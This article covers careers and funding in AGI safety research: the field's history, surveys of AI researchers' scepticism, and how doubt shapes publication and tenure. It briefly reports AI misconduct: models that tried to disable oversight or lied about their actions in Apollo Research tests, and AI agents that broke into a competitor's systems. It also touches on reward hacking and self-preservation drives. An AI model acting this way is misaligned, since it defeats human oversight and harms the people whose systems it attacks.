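# Careers and funding in AGI safety research when colleagues or institutions doubt the field

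## What is AGI safety, and why was it long seen as unserious?

AGI safety research aims to prevent a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The field began outside universities around 2000, and for about fifteen years most computer scientists who had heard of it thought it fringe. A researcher who took it up in an ordinary department worked among colleagues who doubted there was anything to study and who had a say in whether the researcher kept the job. Attitudes changed sharply between 2020 and 2026, but doubts remain, and some of the early doubt was well founded.

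### The terms

People use "AGI" to mean different things. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the term's popularity to computer scientists who felt their field had grown too narrow, and reports that some prominent researchers think large language models already qualify. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who helped coin the term, uses it to mean a machine that outperforms a typical person at nearly every mental task people can do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Legg had changed the criteria since the two discussed the term a year earlier. A forecast of AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

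AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from any AI system, including driverless cars. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but point out that people in the field tend to describe their goal instead as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss.

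A colleague can consistently accept AI safety and reject AGI safety. *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a 2015 viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. The car takes the order literally and drives at 125 miles an hour. The viewpoint was written by Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Eric Horvitz, a former president. They urged colleagues to work hard on problems like the car's, and remarked that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on the same theme. They were much less worried about superintelligence itself, writing that computer scientists should keep looking into a loss of control even if they judged the risk very small and far in the future. So the same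 technical problem, a machine that follows the words of an instruction but misses the intent, seemed pressing to them in a car and remote in a machine more intelligent than its makers. People who accept AGI safety and people who accept only AI safety differ mostly in how capable they expect machines to become, and how soon.

### How a university decides who stays

That difference of opinion matters more in a university than in most workplaces, because universities formally ask a person's peers to judge their work. The details vary by country, but in the United States, a new professor has usually spent five or six years on a doctorate, and often a few more in temporary research posts, before starting on the tenure track, a fixed-term post that leads to either a permanent job or dismissal, usually after five to seven years.

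During those years the professor has to publish, which in most sciences means in journals. In machine learning, the papers that count mostly appear at a few selective conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, where a handful of anonymous researchers judge each submission. Other researchers also need to cite the work, because committees treat citations as a sign that it was used. The professor also has to win grants, which pay for students and equipment and usually depend on another panel of specialists.

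Near the end, the candidate hands in a file of all this. The department then asks senior professors at other universities, often about ten, how important the work is and whether they would give this person tenure. The tenured members of the department read the replies and vote. A college committee, a dean and a provost or president review the vote and can overturn it.

Nearly every step therefore depends on the judgement of people already established in the candidate's area, and a new subject has few of them. Even if nobody is hostile, a lukewarm letter from a professor who has never quite seen the point of the subject is enough to hurt a candidate.

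### Beginnings outside the universities

AGI safety developed without any of these institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI with no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, its first aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to give it those values, and the institute turned to that problem.

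The institute was an odd research organisation. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute co-organised an annual Singularity Summit whose programme covered AI, robotics and regenerative medicine. It began full-time technical research, mostly mathematics, only in 2013. Much of the field's thinking appeared as forum posts, and people could join the discussion without a degree and get an answer within hours.

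Safety researchers outside academia continued to avoid the usual machine-learning venues. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote about the reasons they gave. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

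### The way in

Two established academics did the most to bring the subject into academia. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2003 he had described a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) tells a version in which the machine turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because that yields more paperclips, and resists interference because interference would yield fewer. The story rests on two claims. The first is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine need not be kinder (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"). The second is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources ("instrumental convergence"). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*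 (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience.

In January 2015 leading AI researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's future, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping it beneficial, according to the *January 2015 Newsletter* of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting. A year later researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worry into problems a machine-learning student could test. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the earlier paper's five problems, none of which requires a belief in AGI: side effects (damage done on the way to a goal), reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), supervising systems at scale, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training.

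The other academic was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. In 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, a large donor close to the effective altruism movement (people who try to do the most good per dollar or hour, and who took up AI risk early). Open Philanthropy wanted a well-funded centre at a major university to establish the subject within mainstream AI, but was unsure this would work. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) reports that staff gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think its reputation reasonably good. The staff knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on these risks.

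A place in a university was not always permanent. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the institute's final report, in which Anders Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty. The closing statement and the final report both give the institute's side.

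### Why most researchers dismissed it

The best record of early mainstream opinion comes from a panel of leading AI researchers that the AAAI convened in 2008. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel attributed these ideas to futurists and science-fiction writers, and one subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The chairs added that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Selman later recalled in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist.

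The sceptics' strongest argument was that researchers had nothing to experiment on. No system in 2009 had broad goals or could plan how to get around its overseers, so the case for worrying about AGI rested on thought experiments and a mathematical model of an ideal agent that advanced AI might or might not resemble. People in the field concede this. Burden et al., who think the risk is real, call the astronomer Martin Rees's early scepticism "perfectly reasonable" because the ideas then lacked both a formal framework and observations. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares people who deny AI risk to climate-change deniers, but accepts that doubt about superintelligent systems counts as scepticism, since they don't exist and nobody can test them.

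The arguments themselves also had gaps. Burden et al. credit the researcher Ben Garfinkel with an objection to instrumental convergence based on an analogy with aeroplanes. Most ways of arranging open and closed windows on a plane leave at least one open, but engineers choose the rare arrangement with all of them shut. Perhaps AI developers will likewise choose the rare designs that don't grab resources. The reply is that engineers can see an open window, whereas a capable system might hide its goals.

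Still, the lack of testing did not disprove the danger, and the sceptics sometimes claimed too much. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that nobody had explored the intelligence explosion deeply in formal work, but in the same sentence held that it ran counter to what was known about the limits of computation. Saying that they didn't know whether it could happen would have been easier to defend.

Past hype was a fair reason to distrust predictions of when AGI would arrive. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed the old forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5. But this record has hardly any bearing on what AGI would do, and experts have also underestimated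 progress. Selman described a change of mood among a good fraction of AI researchers about five years after the panel, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Selman added that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that made this possible, and that many researchers had already moved away from neural nets.

The association with science fiction was a much weaker reason to dismiss the field, because a danger's resemblance to a film isn't evidence for or against it. Rees likened belief in a coming "singularity", a point where technical progress becomes too fast to follow, to belief in the Rapture. Yampolskiy collected a page of terms that critics had used, among them "Terminator-like fantasies", "crypto-religious" and "Frankenstein complex". The field did contribute to the association, since one institute named itself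 after the singularity and ran a summit on it.

Doubts about quality were better founded, and they did not come only from outsiders. In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of five recent results that MIRI had picked as noteworthy. One had appeared in a conference's proceedings; the rest were preprints or unpublished. The reviewers included seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who all co-wrote *Concrete Problems* that year. Overall they found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The published paper was an exception, and so specialised that Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone to review it. The advisers largely agreed that the programme was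 especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, which is the route AI then took. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, then raised its support to $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017). So a careful reader in 2016 had decent grounds to doubt MIRI's mathematics. MIRI's reputation also affected people working on other things, to whom those doubts did not apply. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association.

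Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were also wary of the AI safety community, in the way people are wary of a stranger trying to convert them. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines the field's forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It describes overlapping communities, rooted in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, that have merged into one with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Much of the field's money came from the same circle. Even Berkeley's centre, the academic flagship, was launched with a grant from Open Philanthropy, which reports renewing it in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed and colleagues' point that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation,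 and proposes explicit rules for checking the community's claims.

It was reasonable to want outside checks on work that friends fund, review and cite, but less so to treat the funding as a refutation. The same suspicion can apply to AI researchers, whose careers and stock options, Yampolskiy points out, depend on the belief that their product is safe.

### What changed by 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that it was hard to claim that only outsiders worried. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of the assumptions behind such fears,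 notes that the warning soon reached the European Parliament in a speech, and that by October 2024 Bengio was chairing a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models from late 2023. Testing also began to supply the experiments the field had lacked. In December 2024 the non-profit Apollo Research reported that several leading models, when given a goal that conflicted with their developers' wishes, sometimes tried to disable their oversight or lied about what they had done. Critics quoted by Transformer, who also take the risk seriously, replied that a small, tight-knit group had written most such papers and might be over-reading the results, much as researchers did with signing apes fifty years ago. The subject is now "super, super hot" in computer science departments, according to Saphra,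 and applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

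## How sceptical are AI researchers now, and what do they object to?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys now think catastrophic risk deserves their field's attention. Many of them also think others exaggerate the danger, and few name extinction as their chief worry. Every survey has had a low response rate or a small sample, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded, so there is no single percentage of "sceptics" to quote.

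### How one person can hold both views

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the survey that asked most directly about scepticism, but it is small. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS. Field also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Ten were safety researchers.

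Field took the most common objections to AI safety from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, turned them into nine statements, and asked people how much they agreed with each. AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a stricter definition than most. The last three columns of the table show average answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

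| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
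| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced enough AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

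The 77% who want researchers to be concerned and the 43% who call the risks overstated add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% think both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about.

A researcher can consistently hold both views. "Overstated" is a comparison with what other people claim, and Field mentions that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. A researcher who puts it at 2% will think that figure wildly overstated, but can still want colleagues to work on the problem, because a 2% chance of losing everyone is high. The statement about concern also doesn't mention AGI, so someone who expects AGI in 2100 could agree with it because of AI-assisted bioweapons. Agreeing required no commitment, since Field did not ask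 whether respondents would hire a safety researcher or give up a grant to one.

Field sees two world views in the answers. In one, AI is a controllable tool with no goals of its own, people can switch it off, the risks are overstated, and AGI should come soon. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent, closer to a new species than to software, and will develop drives of its own. The second view is more common among safety researchers.

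The evidence for two camps is weaker than this suggests. Field found groups of loosely correlated statements, not groups of people. The correlation between thinking AGI is too far off and thinking the risks are overstated is 0.33, so one answer accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Many respondents must mix the two views, as the overlap above also implies.

Nine in ten of the people Field wrote to did not reply. Field suspects that people already interested in safety were more likely to answer and sceptics less likely, which would make the 77% too high by an unknown amount. The ten safety researchers who answered hardly affect that figure, which would still be about 75% without them. The averages in their own column are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered this part.

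### Unfamiliarity or disagreement?

Field's explanation for the scepticism is that many experts have never encountered the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence" (different goals calling for the same intermediate steps), as had 70% of academics. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but the body of the paper gives it as the share who knew the term well or fairly well.) A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated or to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving system.

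Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the doubt, but the data do not show that it explains much. The correlations are weak, at 0.23 and 0.30, and they could run the other way, because people who worry about AI go and read about it. The handful of safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry the most, may also account for part of the correlations. Knowing a technical term is also a poor test of whether somebody has considered the idea. More than half the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced systems, which is most of what "instrumental convergence" means, and 43% were just as vague about "empirical risk minimization", a standard term in machine learning.

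Field also tested whether reading the arguments would make respondents more concerned. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an old warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about technology in general, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Average concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents spent only a few minutes reading, so this doesn't rule out that spending more time with the arguments would change minds.

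The interviews that Field drew on are better evidence. In February and March 2022, some months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded to it, 55 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. Researchers who had already heard of AI alignment accepted it only slightly more often than those who had not, which suggests that ignorance of the field isn't the main obstacle.

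Some of those who rejected the argument expected developers to solve the problem in the ordinary course of making AI work. Others said that companies would test systems and catch the failures before release, or that nobody would give a system such a badly chosen objective. Some pointed out that humans are not aligned with one another either, and society copes. These are predictions about how engineering will go, and a well-read person can hold any of them. Seventeen interviewees said they were more concerned about people misusing AI.

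The sample was not neutral. Gates recalled that usually under 5% of people responded to the invitation, which offered payment and did not mention AI safety, and thought this favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates did not ask everyone every question. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. An hour with a sympathetic interviewer apparently had more effect than Field's short passages, at least by the participants' own account.

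### Reactions in 2022, face to face and on paper

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, approached researchers as a colleague rather than as an interviewer like Gates, which is closer to the situation of most people who want to work on AGI safety. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, counting everything from short chats to invited talks. Most were with other doctoral students, many of them at two events for young machine-learning researchers where he stood beside a poster inviting questions about AI safety.

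People were more open than he had expected. They asked questions and often wanted to know how they could contribute. But they found deliberate harm, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much easier to believe in than accidental harm from an AI system. Many assumed that "AI safety" meant fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars.

In Hobbhahn's conversations, more senior listeners were more likely to dismiss AI safety quickly. He suggested this was because professors had built their reputations on their current subject, had far more experience than the student talking to them, and had seen several rounds of hype come to nothing. He had talked to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued, and he warned against treating this as strong evidence. His caveat matters because senior academics sit on hiring and tenure committees, and a few awkward conversations in Tübingen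 can't show that they are generally hostile.

Hobbhahn's pitches went badly when they began with extinction. Listeners who could not picture how AI might kill everyone concluded that he wanted attention or did not do serious research. He sympathised, and said he would react the same way to someone who predicted extinction from fertiliser. Listeners were more interested when he described AI as hard to control, or said that people do not understand what a model does. But those he persuaded rarely changed what they worked on, because they knew that safety papers might be hard to publish and that colleagues might not take them seriously.

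A small test that winter found similar preferences. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) recruited about 28 researchers, picked at random from those who had published at three leading conferences, to read or watch eight introductions to the subject. Participants rated each for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. The favourite was a set of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from AI systems that seek power came last. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence from AI researchers.

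The ranking has problems. The readers saw the authors' names, read the texts in a set order, and gave second place to a talk by Gates, one of the two people running the test. They could also like a text without being persuaded by it. One commenter observed that the two least popular pieces were the most direct about extinction, so the readers may have disliked the conclusion more than the style. Gates and Burns could not separate these two explanations.

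Hobbhahn's account describes academics in 2022, before most of them had used a capable chatbot. He already found his conversations with them much easier than three years earlier. The mood he describes is best treated as out of date, though academics still prefer evidence to thought experiments.

### What the large surveys add

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the two biggest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. Between 37.8% and 51.4% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

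A group at University College London got a very different impression when they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They analysed 4,260 researchers' answers from June and July 2024. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and a further 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, ahead of misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

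Both results can be true because the surveys asked different questions. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about fake news, which is already here, and would look unconcerned in a survey that asks only for their greatest worry. Asking for a probability can overstate concern, because people may give a number for a risk they had never considered. Together, the two surveys suggest that a researcher's typical colleague gives the risk some probability but does not think about it much.

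O'Donovan and colleagues go further and call the 3% a corrective to the field of AI safety. They take it to mean that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. But they did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have meant something modest by it.

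Critics have also questioned each survey's method. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, whose 2015 viewpoint treated runaway cars as a more serious concern than runaway superintelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered critics at length in *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those invited took part, compared with 4% for the London survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

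That last figure refutes the suspicion that worried people were especially likely to answer the survey. It is weaker evidence against Dietterich's complaint that the wording influences people's answers. And if people who have barely thought about the question give the same number as people who have thought about it a lot, the number may not reflect much thought. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but rightly argues that they at least disprove the old assurance that nobody who works in AI is worried.

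The AAAI is the field's main scientific society, and its panel dismissed the subject in 2009. In 2025 it published a survey of 475 people. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

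### What has moved since

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 AI Impacts survey to 2047 a year later. But researchers' risk estimates changed little, and the median chance of something like extinction has been at least 5% in every round since 2016. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still described the results as forthcoming in October 2025.

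Some of the older answers are also out of date. By September 2026, people were using AI to answer mathematical problems unsolved for decades, and AI had helped scientists design new viruses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Field defined AGI as AI that beats the best scientists at research, and the 42% who thought it too distant to worry about had answered by January 2025.

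In the newest survey, which is also one of the smallest, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. On that definition, 22% said AGI already exists, another 44% expected it within five years, and only 4% thought it impossible.

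Cybernews also asked about AI that improves itself with little human help. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Thirty-nine per cent wanted frontier development to slow down, 16% wanted a temporary halt, and about a quarter would keep the present pace. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

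The survey suggests that "AGI is too far away" has become a minority position among researchers who answer surveys, but comparing it with the older figures doesn't establish a broader change of mind. Asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 20% chose misaligned AI, whereas only 3% or 4% of the London group's respondents named existential risk or alignment. But Cybernews offered a short list of answers, while the London group had people write their own. The 103 Cybernews respondents also answered a month after heavy news coverage of AI risk. Misuse by people remained the top worry, at 38%, as it was for Hobbhahn's listeners and the London respondents.

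### The objections that remain

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, replied on Bloomberg TV that such fears were "much more science fiction than science". Asianet Newsable reported that he suspected a wave of publicity meant partly to influence regulation, and that he thought talk of extinction could distract from useful safety work. He accepts that AI carries real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wants the industry to treat them as engineering problems by improving testing and safeguards.

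The suspicion about motives does not fit Coxon well, since Coxon gave up a job to issue the warning, and a motive would not make the warning false. Ng's objection about the science is stronger, because nobody has a method for arriving at 10%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not an unreasonable estimate" but conceded in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. That also means nobody can show the risk is negligible, and Hinton concluded that people should be cautious.

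The other reply to Ng is that some of the fiction has started to happen. According to the Los Angeles Times, 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, working together on a problem in the summer of 2026, broke into a competitor's systems in order to solve it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who in 2016 judged MIRI's mathematics unlikely to help, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A break-in is far from extinction, but it does show a system doing harm in pursuit of a goal, which was only a thought experiment in 2009.

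Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who coined the phrase "AI as normal technology", make a more careful case. They think the warnings are sincere rather than a marketing trick, but that the people who issue them are wrong and are making AI safety harder. They also concede more than most critics do. They agree with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preparing for rare disasters, and point to the neglect of pandemic planning even after COVID. They think swarms of AI agents could conceivably take over much of the internet, and want security researchers to study the possibility.

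These sceptics disagree with AGI safety researchers about the danger AI adds. They think it amplifies existing dangers, such as weak computer security and poor defences against disease, and that the remedy is to strengthen those defences. They argue that better-aligned models would not fix these weaknesses. They also doubt that louder alarm leads to better policy, and point out that the hacks by AI agents drew a few headlines while Coxon's prediction of extinction drew far more.

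The attention argument also gives people who think the danger is real a reason to talk about extinction, if a prediction of extinction could interest the public and a real intrusion by AI agents could not. The central disagreement is over whether AI only makes human attackers stronger. If so, better defences are the right answer and alignment is a side issue. But a system that can pursue its own aims would look for gaps the defenders had missed, so what it is trying to do would matter a great deal. Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were on the horizon. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a detailed account of how such models would cause extinction, and nobody has one that convinces them.

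Many researchers object on technical grounds instead. One of Field's respondents complained that Aschenbrenner's scenario extended a line on a graph, and that trends cannot predict the future. In October 2026, 52% of the Cybernews respondents still thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. But that objection has become a weaker reason to ignore the subject. Two-thirds of the same sample thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, so some of those who think a breakthrough is needed must expect it soon.

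Almost none of these objections are to safety research itself. Ng wants more testing, Narayanan and Kapoor want more spending on catastrophic risks, and only 17% of Field's respondents thought safety work was often a waste of time. A professor who dismisses the risk of extinction may still be happy for a student to study why a model ignores its instructions.

The exception is the view that research on AGI in particular is premature. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared such research to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean replied in a 2023 catalogue of sceptical arguments that safety methods may take longer to develop than AGI itself, so researchers who wait for AGI may not have them ready in time. Littman had the stronger argument in 2015, when there was nothing yet to test, but it is much harder to make about agents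 that already break into other companies' computers.

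## How does scepticism affect hiring, publication and tenure?

Because few researchers object to safety research as such, a colleague's doubt usually leads to a less enthusiastic reference letter, a lower grant score, or a paper the department gives little weight, and seldom to an open refusal. How much this has harmed the careers of people who work on AGI safety is largely unknown. Universities keep tenure files confidential, and there seems to be no public count of how many candidates from the field have come up for tenure or how many were denied it.

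One well-documented early career in the field, Roman Yampolskiy's, went well. He joined the University of Louisville as an assistant professor in 2008 and became an associate professor in July 2014, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Between those dates he started publishing on AI safety, a term he coined in 2011. In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), he recalled that the subject was "science fiction at the time", with no funding, journals or conferences. He still has tenure, but his doctorate was on catching bots in online poker, and the World Economic Forum's *Roman V. Yampolskiy* describes him as founder and director of the university's Cyber Security Lab and the winner of several teaching awards. Louisville could promote a security researcher and popular teacher without taking any view on superintelligence. His success also can't show how many others failed, because people who are denied tenure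 usually leave and are rarely profiled.

### How a doubt becomes a cost

Scepticism can affect publication through the choice of reviewers. Suppose a professor submits a conference paper on how a model might deceive the people who oversee it. Few people work on the same question, and many of them know the author, so the paper may go to someone in a neighbouring area, who may find the experiments sound but not see why they were worth running. Reviewers judge significance as well as correctness, and at a selective conference a middling score for significance can be enough to get a paper rejected. The author may never learn that doubts about AGI contributed to the decision.

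Some authors avoid this by publishing elsewhere, often on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Preprints, which are papers posted online before review, carry no stigma in machine learning. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. But a tenure committee will expect most preprints to become conference papers eventually, and it may not count a forum post at all.

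Some researchers skip conferences because publishing takes too much time. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in frontier AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center points out that somebody who expects AGI to take off within two years may not want to spend that time writing. That is sensible if the forecast is right, but an assistant professor who acts on it and turns out to be wrong will have few publications when they come up for tenure.

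Sceptics also have a fair complaint about publication. Researchers in natural language processing told Transformer that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the computations inside a model, reinvent existing methods because they ignore the established venues. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, wrote that some of the unsupported claims on LessWrong lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the point where confidence is highest and knowledge lowest. This reputation also affects careful researchers who post there.

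Citation counts depend on how many people work on a question. If only a few dozen groups do, even an excellent paper will collect fewer citations than an ordinary paper on image recognition, and many will come from the author's friends. A committee that compares raw counts will judge the candidate weak, and one that checks who cited the work may suspect a clique.

These effects combine in the outside letters. According to the AAUP, the main association of American professors, universities in the United States came to treat tenured specialists in a similar field as the best judges of a candidate only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Before that, trustees, presidents and department heads decided. The newer practice works well when a similar field exists. In 2018, for example, the senior professors closest to AGI safety worked on robustness or on reinforcement learning (training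 by reward), and they would naturally compare the candidate with the best young researchers in their own area.

Scepticism can affect an AGI safety researcher's tenure case even when their own department supports them. In the National Association of Scholars' *What Good Is Tenure?*, a former university administrator recalls that candidates could typically rely on unanimous support from their own department. They had a harder time with the college and university committees, whose members had often never met them and gave "no points for unrealized promise". That standard is awkward for AGI safety research, whose main justification is a danger that has not yet arrived.

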